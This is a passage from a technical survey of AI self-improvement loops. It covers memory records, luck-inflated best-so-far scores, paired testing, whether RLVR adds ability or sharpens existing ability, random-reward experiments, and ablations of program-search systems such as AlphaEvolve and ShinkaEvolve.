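Adding rules to the records lowered the average by about four points. The temporary-guidance method also learned from past results which kind of guidance to write, so discarding the guidance does not fully explain its lead over plain records.

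In these results, raw records worked better than stored rules, while Ouyang and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of writing lessons, so neither ranking holds in general. The model alone can make a large difference. On the household tasks, an established method that stores general rules raised one model's success rate from 70.4% to 88.0% and cut another's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

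Removing a bad entry can also leave agents without information they need. *StateWise* (2026) changed one memory record in each of 150 cases and kept everything else the same. The corrupted record led agents to fail tasks and take unsafe actions. Without the record, they did less harm but lacked information they needed to finish, which only a corrected record would have supplied. An entry should therefore point to the attempt it came from, so that someone can correct it.

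### Why the best score is too high

Archives and single best versions avoid many of these problems because a score decides what enters. But the highest score is partly luck, as in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's example of a loop that makes no real progress. The size of the error depends on the number of test items. Suppose twenty candidates are equally good, each truly 60% accurate, and a developer tests each on 25 items. A candidate's score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or 9.8 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent accuracy of the winner is

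60% + 1.87 × 9.8% ≈ 78%.

The 18 extra points are pure luck. This excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so the winner would appear to score about 69% on 100 items and 65% on 400.

A candidate that wins by luck also makes the loop more likely to reject real improvements. If it scored 20 out of 25, a new candidate that is truly 70% accurate would have only a 9% chance of beating it.

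A best-so-far curve plots the highest score up to each point, so it cannot fall. For the equally good candidates above, its average would rise from 60% after one candidate to 71% after five, 75% after ten and 78% after twenty.

**Fresh test items** remove this inflation, so the winner's expected score on them is 60%. The standard error would still be 9.8 points with 25 fresh items, but about 2.4 with 400. Novikov and colleagues used recent workloads that the search had not used to test a rule AlphaEvolve had found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They then deployed the rule and measured an average saving of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

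**Repeated runs** help when a candidate's results vary from one run to the next. If each item's result were independent across runs, four runs on the same 25 items would halve the inflation to about 9 points. But if a candidate always gets the same items right, any inflation comes from the choice of items. Repeating the test would not reduce it, and only testing on new items can reveal it.

**Paired comparison** tests the old and new versions on the same items and looks only at those where their results differ. Suppose the old version gets 120 of 200 items right and the new one 132. If each had been tested on a separate set of items, the 6-percentage-point difference would have a standard error of 4.8 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose they were tested on the same items and differed on only 20, with the new version right on 16 and the old one on 4. If the versions were equally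 good, each of those 20 items would be like a coin toss, and the new version would win 16 or more only 0.6% of the time.

Pairing removes the noise caused by differences in item difficulty, but testing many candidates still raises the chance that one wins by luck. If twenty candidates were each only as good as the old version, and each disagreed with it on 20 items, the chance that at least one would win 16 or more of its 20 would be about 11%. A gate that tests many candidates therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second test of the winner on new items.

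### A best-so-far gate in legal work

Geng and Liu's legal study shows why such a gate is appealing and why its results are hard to interpret. Their benchmark, Harvey LAB, contains 1,251 legal tasks. In each task, an agent reads a set of documents and produces work that a model grades against a hidden list of criteria. They chose ten hard tasks for the experiment, with 545 criteria in total.

The loop began with no skills, tools or stored legal knowledge and ran for ten steps. In each step, an agent attempted all ten tasks, and a "learner" model used the graded results to propose a few edits to the system. The learner saw only redacted feedback, without case facts or the text of the criteria. A new version replaced the accepted one only if its pass rate was strictly higher. Otherwise, the loop restored the accepted version and archived the rejected one.

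With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the gated accuracy rose from 45.3% to 55.8%. The accuracy of the raw candidates swung by several points between neighbouring steps throughout the run. A second run with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 ended within 0.4 points of the first. Geng and Liu conclude that the loop accumulated useful procedures that would transfer to other tasks.

The curve alone cannot support that conclusion, because every step used the same ten tasks. To estimate roughly how much luck might contribute, suppose that the edits did nothing and that each criterion was a coin toss in every step. If the gate compared totals over all 545 criteria, the best of ten steps would look about 3 points better than the average. If the loop kept the best result for each task separately, each score would depend on only about 55 criteria, and the combined gain would be about 10 points, almost as large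 as the reported one. Geng and Liu plot the best-so-far scores task by task, so the second case may be closer to what happened. Real criteria are not coin tosses, and the true noise could be smaller or larger. The close agreement between the two runs does not rule out luck, since the same selection could have lifted both.

A larger comparison in the same study is better evidence that the finished system helps. Across all 1,251 tasks, it raised the share of criteria that GPT-5.4-mini met from 68.2% to 82.0%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the library has as many skills as the benchmark has tasks and selects them by task identifier, so these tasks were not new to the system. A direct test of transfer would run the starting and final versions several times each on new legal tasks.

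Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, checked best-so-far results on fresh data. They used private tests to rescore each new best program from 30 runs of program search on competition problems. Two of the four search systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

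### Keeping failures and variety

A record that holds only winners doesn't show what has already failed. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of program search and found that about 30% of the lines of code that models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Deleted lines typically returned after five steps, and the share of added lines that were repeats grew over time in 118 of the runs. Some of these reversals may be sensible, since a line that failed in one program can work in another. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier versions deleted, but they did not test this.

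Failures are also useful within a single task. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that rewrote their memory at each step with agents that only added to it. An error message remained in the rewritten memory after two steps in 26% of cases and after five steps in fewer than 1%. Agents that rewrote their memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for those that only added to it.

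Older programs can be worth keeping even after a better one appears, because tuning can improve them. Pelleriti and colleagues automatically tuned the numerical settings of programs from the middle of mathematical searches, using 24 evaluations for each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the search's final result. On one geometry problem, the search ended at a score of 0.521, but a tuned earlier program reached 0.886.

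The loop needs to save programs, not just the prompts that produced them. Rerunning the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each produced programs that typically reached 76% of the original score and almost never matched the original code.

### Checking each change to memory

Keeping everything eventually makes the record too large to use, so an agent has to decide what to add, correct, delete and read. The outcome of a task is a poor guide to these decisions. If an agent stores a fact correctly but then fails because of an arithmetic mistake, a reward based only on the outcome would discourage the correct entry.

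*Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using two verifiers to train an agent to manage its memory. The agent can add, revise or delete long-term entries, and retrieve, filter, summarise or restore material for the current step. A *local verifier* scores each operation, for example by checking whether the evidence supports a new entry or justifies a deletion. A *global verifier* examines the whole attempt and checks whether the final memory agrees with what the agent observed. Both verifiers are language models, and the agent works without them after training.

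The training tasks were HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on those questions and on two benchmarks it had not trained on.

| Feedback during training | HotpotQA | Household tasks | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task outcome only | 53.1 | 40.2 | 33.9 |
| Task outcome and local verifier | 58.3 | 44.7 | 39.8 |
| Global feedback | 60.2 | 43.3 | 38.0 |
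| Global feedback and local verifier | 62.8 | 46.3 | 43.4 |

Adding the local verifier to outcome rewards improved results by 4.5 to 5.9 points, which is good evidence that checking individual memory operations helps. The gains from global feedback are harder to attribute because that feedback also included programmatic scores for efficiency and for finding the right supporting facts. On a fifth benchmark, made up of planning problems, the version without verifiers did slightly better.

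Sun and colleagues cleared the memory after every task, so their results concern how an agent manages information within one task. They do not show whether the same training would stop a wrong lesson from passing to the next task. The trained model may also have learned the verifiers' mistakes.

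## Whether the verifier adds ability or brings out what is there

The generator writes everything a loop keeps. Some researchers conclude that the generator therefore limits what the loop can achieve, because filtering changes how often each answer appears but adds no new ones. Others point to loops whose later rounds reached results that the first generator would practically never have produced. If a loop stalls, the developer needs a stronger generator or a teacher on the first view, but more rounds and better-chosen tasks may be enough on the second.

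### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, formalize the first view. They study a model that judges its own answers without outside information. This cannot create information the model lacks, but it can make good answers easier to elicit. They use the term *sharpening* for training that moves probability towards the answers the model itself scores highest.

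The simplest such score is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. This is easy to calculate, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be very hard, because the model writes one word at a time. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40%. After "A" it picks evenly among ten continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After "B" it writes one particular continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Taking the most likely word at each step leads to one of the 6% answers and misses the 36% one.

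When training balances the score against a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(score(y) / β).

If the score is the logarithm of the answer's probability and β is 1, the formula squares every probability and rescales the results. The 36% answer rises to 78%. An answer that starts at zero probability stays there, whatever its score. With an external verifier that scores answers 1 or 0, the formula becomes a version of the odds rule.

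Answers that the base model rarely produces are a more practical problem than answers it can't produce. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this rarity with a *coverage coefficient*, the average of 1/π_base(y*) over the prompts, where π_base(y*) is the base model's probability of giving the best answer y*. If the best answers have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the coefficient is 1,000. In the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. They also prove that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it deliberately explores and can learn about untried answers from the ones it has tried. Their results concern a model that judges itself, whereas a test suite or proof checker adds outside information with each verdict.

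### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when each problem got tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

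With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. Programming tasks, where lucky guesses rarely pass every test, showed the same pattern.

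Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Sampling the trained model more randomly, to restore the variety it had lost, did not close the gap. But a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem before that training, the model solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

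### Training on random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing ability, it might work even when the rewards contain no information about the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. They used GRPO with the same problems each time and changed only the reward rule.

| A response earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
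|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 points |
| It matched the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| It matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 points |
| It put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 points |

Changing the probability of a random reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% also produced gains, at different speeds. At a probability of zero, the model did not change, because every response received the same reward. A random reward accepts good and bad answers equally often, so its J is zero and the theory of random errors predicts no improvement.

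Other model families responded differently. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with random or wrong rewards and improved clearly only with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefited much less on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than its training data. Correct rewards clearly helped more than the others there, and the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

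Part of the MATH-500 gain came from a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before training, 65% of its responses included Python code in the reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that increase alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, which accounts for nearly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every response with a sentence saying that it would use Python, and its score rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

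### Three explanations for the gains

In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one batch of responses can change the probability of a token. A common setting keeps the ratio of new to old probability between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, rewards can no longer raise the token's probability, but penalties can still lower it. Below 0.8, only rewards still have an effect. Random rewards and penalties cancel on average within this range, so the net effect is to push tokens outside it back toward it.

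A token that starts with a probability of 85% would have to reach 102% to pass the upper limit, so it never receives the downward correction. It can still fall below the lower limit and receive the upward one. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely, and the model does more of what it already did. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the steady gain disappeared, and individual runs improved or declined by chance.

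Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. However, that calculation compares only sizes, and a small correction that always points the same way can have more effect than a larger update that averages to zero.

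The second explanation is that the benchmark had leaked into the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to zero and 2.0%. Training with random rewards could therefore raise the score by making the model better at retrieving stored answers. Formatting also contributed. The Qwen base model did worse with the official chat format, and some of the apparent gain only recovered that loss.

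Wu, Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which it could not have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, did not reliably improve with random ones, and collapsed in accuracy when the worst answers earned the highest rewards. With correct rewards, its average score passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. The correct reward was a score between 0 and 1 that measured how close an answer was, so it carried more information than the pass-or-fail reward in the MATH-500 experiment. That may have widened the gap between correct and random rewards, but it does not explain why random rewards stopped working.

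Chen, Li and colleagues propose model strength as a third explanation. Suppose n of G responses are correct. They calculate that random rewards reduce the training signal for the correct responses by an average of n(G − n)/G. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. A stronger model therefore loses less and trains more smoothly. But n(G − n)/G is also the whole signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so no signal is left on average. The formula helps explain why strong models are harmed less, but not why they improve. Random rewards also improved a strong model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama, which supports the theory, although the researchers note that its base and teacher models were both contaminated on MATH-500.

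*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated a model's strength from the quality of its responses. The researchers trained two versions of OLMo-2 7B on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, over 16 runs, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of main pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more selective data.

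| Source of the responses | Version trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the quality of the responses cannot fully explain the gain. Gains on synthetic problems also rule out benchmark leakage as the only cause. The best results are much weaker evidence than the averages, because picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing which answers are correct, and so the selection acts as a verifier.

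Even the content of the training problems may not matter much. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a still later version of the model with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, but it can prompt the model to practise a useful style of answer.

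Memorised problems and formatting probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but the synthetic results show that random training can occasionally bring out other habits. The role of clipping is unclear because two groups removed it and got opposite results. The size of the effect matters for the wider dispute because a developer who saw only the 29.1-point gain would credit the verifier with all of it, even though random rewards produced almost three quarters as much. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control, particularly for Qwen models.

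### How rare steps become common

The second view starts from the fact that training on one problem changes a model's answers to others. In the earlier 20-step example, the generator gets each step right 30% of the time, so it gets the whole solution right 3.5 times in 100 billion. A verifier that multiplied the odds of whole solutions by 18 would raise this only to about 63 in 100 billion. But if the model could practise the individual steps on shorter problems, the same multiplier would raise its success rate on each step from 30% to 89%, and it would get the whole solution right about 9% of the time. This requires short problems that contain the same steps, and skills that carry over to longer problems. This happened in STaR's arithmetic runs, where the model learned to add longer numbers after it had mastered shorter ones.

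AlphaZero began with random moves and learned through self-play to beat the champion chess program. A player choosing at random among 30 legal moves each turn would play any particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10^59 games. The first version of AlphaZero could in principle have played any of the later version's games, but no realistic amount of sampling from it would have produced them.

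AlphaZero's training had two advantages over that of most language models. First, it searched ahead before each move and learned from the moves the search chose, which were better than the network's first guesses. Second, it always faced an opponent of equal strength, so it won some games and lost others at every stage. A language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no useful reward from it. Yue and colleagues suggest that poor exploration or a lack of repeated interaction with an environment may explain why RLVR, unlike game-playing systems, has not found new strategies.

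An external record of earlier progress can make rare results reachable without changing the model. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program, for example, took 15 rounds of edits. Because an archive stored that progress, the model had to find only the next round of edits each time, not all 15 at once. As with step-by-step checking, this works only if the evaluator can detect progress along the way.

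### Coverage after longer training

ProRL is a training method designed to keep a model exploring over long runs. Its developers reported that it extended coverage in areas where the base model was weak. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. The second version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and its base model both solved 2,388 questions. The ProRL model also solved 48 that the base model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the base model did solve, and a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

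Training added ability on a few tasks. An earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the original model on three kinds of generated puzzle, up to the largest number of attempts tested. More often, training made existing successes more reliable. On hard graph-colouring problems, the share solved in one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% of problems in one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30% and the original model 40%.

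Longer training did not always help. On two mathematics benchmarks, coverage rose partway through a run but ended below where it started. In a separate comparison on the same problems, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's solutions can add ability that a verifier's verdict alone does not.

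Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, success with one attempt usually rose while success within 1,024 attempts fell. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark.

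The small number of training responses per problem may help explain the losses. Each of the 200 training steps used 16 responses to each of 512 problems, or about 34 responses per problem over the whole run. If the base model solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts, there was about a 3% chance that at least one of those 34 responses was correct. The final test allowed 1,024 attempts, so it counts many solutions that training had almost no chance to reward. If those solutions need a different strategy from the ones that earned rewards, training can make them rarer.

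Cheng and colleagues also compared the Qwen model's strategies before and after training. The average number of different strategies in up to 16 responses fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which is faster. These strategies may not be new, though, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be absent from 16 responses in 44% of cases.

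Training can raise or lower coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts, just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has. For example, if training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%. A rise in coverage at 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) therefore does not show that the model has gained a new strategy.

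Several other 2026 experiments report wider coverage, but most leave room for the first view.

- *Few attempts.* After three rounds of training, the agent in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen. A task whose success rate rose from 5% to 50% would show the same pattern, because two attempts would now succeed 75% of the time and sixteen attempts before training 56%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found gains when it applied reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished base model, but it tested no more than 32 attempts.
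- *Help from a teacher.* *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families. It first gave the models guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of their ability, so the gain did not come from the verifier alone.
- *An unfair baseline.* *Steepest Paths First* (2026) traces some large coverage gains to a prompt format that stopped the base model from reasoning at length. With the same reasoning format for both models, training still raised one-attempt accuracy by 7.2 points, but it no longer expanded coverage.

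The pattern extends to factual recall. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), trained models had a clear advantage with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. Training had made it easier for the models to recall facts they rarely produced before, and had added few new ones.

### Impossible answers and rare ones

The argument that zero stays zero is correct but rarely applies to a language model, because every answer that fits within the length limit starts with some probability, however small. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no token has a probability of zero. The main exception is a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues, for example,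 sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Such a rule can make an answer impossible during a test, but anyone can change it.

A positive probability of producing a correct answer means little by itself. Choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 100-token answer about once in 10^470 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would eventually find any correct solution, and they base their argument on what base models produce within about a thousand attempts. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, either. A model that fails 16,384 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 1 in 5,500, at the 95% confidence level.

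This settles the logical part of the dispute. The generator's initial probabilities do not set a fixed ceiling on its ability, and saying that a base model "can already" solve a problem is meaningful only if the number of attempts is specified. The two views are also compatible in the case of AlphaZero, whose winning games were possible from the start but far too rare to find by sampling.

This distinction does not determine how much RLVR can improve a model in practice. Current evidence suggests that in mathematics RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, often while reducing coverage somewhat, and that it extends coverage mainly on tasks where the base model seldom succeeds. Most of that evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Leading companies train much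 larger models, and none of these studies measured coverage before and after a training run at that scale.

Coverage also overstates how useful the base model is to people who cannot check its answers. A model that solves a problem once in 2,048 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer. On the graph-colouring problems, a user who could not check the answers would get a correct one 12% of the time from the base model and 96% of the time from the trained one. Even where training adds no new solutions, it makes the model less dependent on a verifier to pick out correct answers.

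## Testing which component does the decisive work

As a model becomes more reliable, it depends less on its verifier, so the component most worth improving can change while a loop runs. The *decisive* component is the one where a change would bring the largest gain from the loop's present state, compared with changes to other components that take similar resources. Every loop needs a generator, but the generator is decisive only if changing it would bring the largest gain.

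### Comparing possible improvements

In the earlier worked example, the generator is right one time in ten, and the verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The table changes one thing at a time. Its last two columns give the chance that the system submits a correct answer within 5 or 50 attempts if it submits the first candidate the verifier accepts.

| Change | Accepted answers that are good | Correct within 5 attempts | Correct within 50 attempts |
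|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 34.4% | 66.6% |
| TPR rises from 90% to 100% | 69.0% | 37.5% | 68.9% |
| Good candidates rise from 10% to 20% | 81.8% | 58.2% | 81.8% |
| FPR falls from 5% to 1% | 90.9% | 36.9% | 90.4% |
| Loop remembers one round and runs another | 97.3% | 96.5% | 97.3% |

Carrying over what the generator learned in one round to the next gives the best result in every column, but only if the generator learns to reproduce the mix of accepted outputs exactly and the verifier's errors in the second round are independent of its errors in the first.

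Whether improving the generator or the verifier helps more depends on the number of attempts. With five attempts, the usual failure is that the generator produces no good candidate, so a better generator adds 23.8 percentage points, while lowering the verifier's false positive rate (FPR) adds only 2.5. With 50 attempts, the generator almost always produces a good candidate, and the main danger is that the system accepts a bad one first. Lowering the FPR then adds 23.8 points, compared with 15.2 for a better generator.

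The ranking also depends on the size of each change. The table compares doubling the good candidates with cutting the false positive rate (FPR) fivefold. Halving the FPR instead would raise the share of accepted answers that are good to 80.0%, slightly less than the 81.8% from doubling the good candidates. A developer therefore has to estimate how much work each change would take as well as how much it would help.

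If the FPR is already zero, as with a proof checker and a correctly stated theorem, work on false positives cannot help. With five attempts, the system in the example would succeed 37.6% of the time. Raising the TPR to 100% would increase that to 41.0%, and doubling the share of good candidates would increase it to 62.9%.

Improving the verifier helps little when good candidates are very rare. Suppose the generator succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. With the original verifier, only 0.18% of accepted answers are good, and cutting the FPR to 1% raises that to just 0.9%. Even a perfect verifier would find a good answer in only 9.5% of 1,000-attempt batches, because the rest contain none. In theory, a remembered loop raises the share of good answers to 0.2%, 3.1%, 36.8% and 91.3% over successive rounds, but a first round of 1,000 candidates would most likely leave it with about 50 wrong answers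 to learn from and no right ones. The developer would do better to make good candidates more common by using a stronger model, easier problems, checks on intermediate steps or a new formulation of the task.

An engineer can check which of these cases applies by having people judge a few hundred candidates, then using their labels to estimate the share of good ones and the two error rates. Repeating this after a round of training can show whether the same errors return.

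### Why removing one component is not enough

Researchers usually measure a component's contribution with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes the component and records how much performance drops. In the worked example, the share of good answers after two rounds would be:

| | No record | Record |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 10% | 10% |
| Verifier | 66.7% | 97.3% |

Removing the verifier from the complete loop eliminates its entire 87.3-point gain, and removing the record reduces the gain by 30.6 points. These losses add up to 117.9 points, more than the total gain, because they overlap. The record is useful only when a verifier selects what goes into it, so adding a record to a loop with no verifier would gain nothing.

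A sound test changes components separately and in combination. With two versions each of the generator, verifier and record, there are eight loops to compare. Replacing a component is also more informative than removing it. For example, replacing a long test suite with a shorter one shows whether the extra tests are worth running, whereas removing the suite shows only whether the loop needs some check.

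All versions of the loop should get the same total compute. Suppose a component raises an attempt's chance of success from 10% to 15% but doubles the compute each attempt uses. If every version gets ten attempts, the component raises the chance of at least one success from 65.1% to 80.3%. With equal compute, the version with the component gets only five attempts, and its chance falls to 55.6%.

The systems being compared should also get the same instructions, because a prompt can contain part of the solution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes expert hints, but in only one of three runs with a plain description of the task. The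 same hints made two simpler methods slightly worse, possibly because the prompt's designers had written them to prevent mistakes that ShinkaEvolve makes.

### Measuring the noise before the effect

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) shows how much repetition such tests need. In its experiment, a language model controlled a simulated robot arm using written rules and facts. A loop rewrote this text while the model's weights stayed fixed. A gate kept a new version of the text only if it passed at least three more validation episodes than the old one and was no less safe. The final tests used 11 families of tasks that required sequences of skills absent from training.

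Before testing any improvement, Yang and Xu ran the starting version three times on 51 tasks. It passed 30, 30 and 31 tasks, but the results of 20 individual tasks changed between runs. From this they estimated that the smallest gain they could reliably detect on 33 tasks was about 25 percentage points with one run and about 14 points with three.

The starting text passed 42 of 99 test episodes, and five improvement runs with later versions of the procedure produced texts that passed between 60 and 84. A baseline without a gate, which kept every change, fell to 24. The missing gate may not account for the whole fall, because the baseline also lacked the memory of rejected changes, the instruction to save model calls and several other parts.

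Yang and Xu also compared two versions of the improvement procedure, with three complete runs of each. When they pooled the episodes, the newer procedure passed 63 more of the 297 episodes than the older one, with a 90% interval of 40 to 86. But two of the three runs with the older procedure had kept the starting text. When Yang and Xu treated each run as one observation, the probability that such a large difference would occur by chance was 15%.

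With three runs per version, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if every run of one version beat every run of the other, the one-sided probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20. Four runs per version would lower it to 1 in 70. Most experiments on components use three runs or fewer, so only large differences are meaningful.

### Simple sampling against evolutionary search

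Gideoni and colleagues tested whether the elaborate archives in program-search systems justify their complexity. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods that used the same scoring programs. The first sampled independent programs from a model and kept the best. The second generated programs in batches of 20 and showed the model three successfully run programs chosen at random from the previous batch, along with their scores. Neither method favoured high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model.

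On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 per method per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the batch method did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each of these problems because of the expense, so a lucky or unlucky run could have changed some of these results. On ten optimisation tasks from a programming benchmark, with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

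These results count against complicated records but not all records, because the batch method also carried programs from one round to the next. It matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, while independent sampling did so in only two. First drafts in these competitions almost never ran, so both simple methods also needed a repair step that returned error messages to the model. Results on one geometry problem also favoured longer development. AlphaEvolve placed 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, while the simple methods placed 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. However, AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its record of earlier programs may not explain the difference.

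Ablations of CodeEvolve, the open system that combines islands with a MAP-Elites archive, seem to contradict these findings. Assumpção and colleagues compared the full system with a basic evolutionary search and with a version that repeatedly gave the model the same starting program. The full system produced the single best result on every problem and the best average on most. On the problem of packing 26 circles, the basic search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system.

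CodeEvolve also varied the archive when packing 32 circles. Only versions with a MAP-Elites archive beat AlphaEvolve's reported result. That took only a small improvement, since AlphaEvolve's radii added up to 2.93794 and CodeEvolve's best total was 2.93957. Copying programs between neighbouring islands helped, but connecting every island to every other was barely better than keeping them all separate, probably because the islands became too similar.

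The two studies used different generators, which may explain much of the disagreement. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the simple methods, while the CodeEvolve ablations used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller model. ShinkaEvolve's best total for 26 circles was 2.63598 with Gemini models in the first study and 2.61551 with Qwen in the second, where CodeEvolve reached 2.63598 with Qwen. A good archive may therefore help a weaker generator reach results that a stronger one can reach by simple sampling. Budgets and settings also differed, so settling this would require running both models with both kinds of search. Neither study varied the verifier's accuracy.

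### Changing the problem

Gideoni and colleagues obtained a larger improvement by changing what the programs searched for. One of the nine problems concerns the uncertainty constant. Each suitable function gives an upper limit on this constant, and a smaller limit is better. The best limit before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521.

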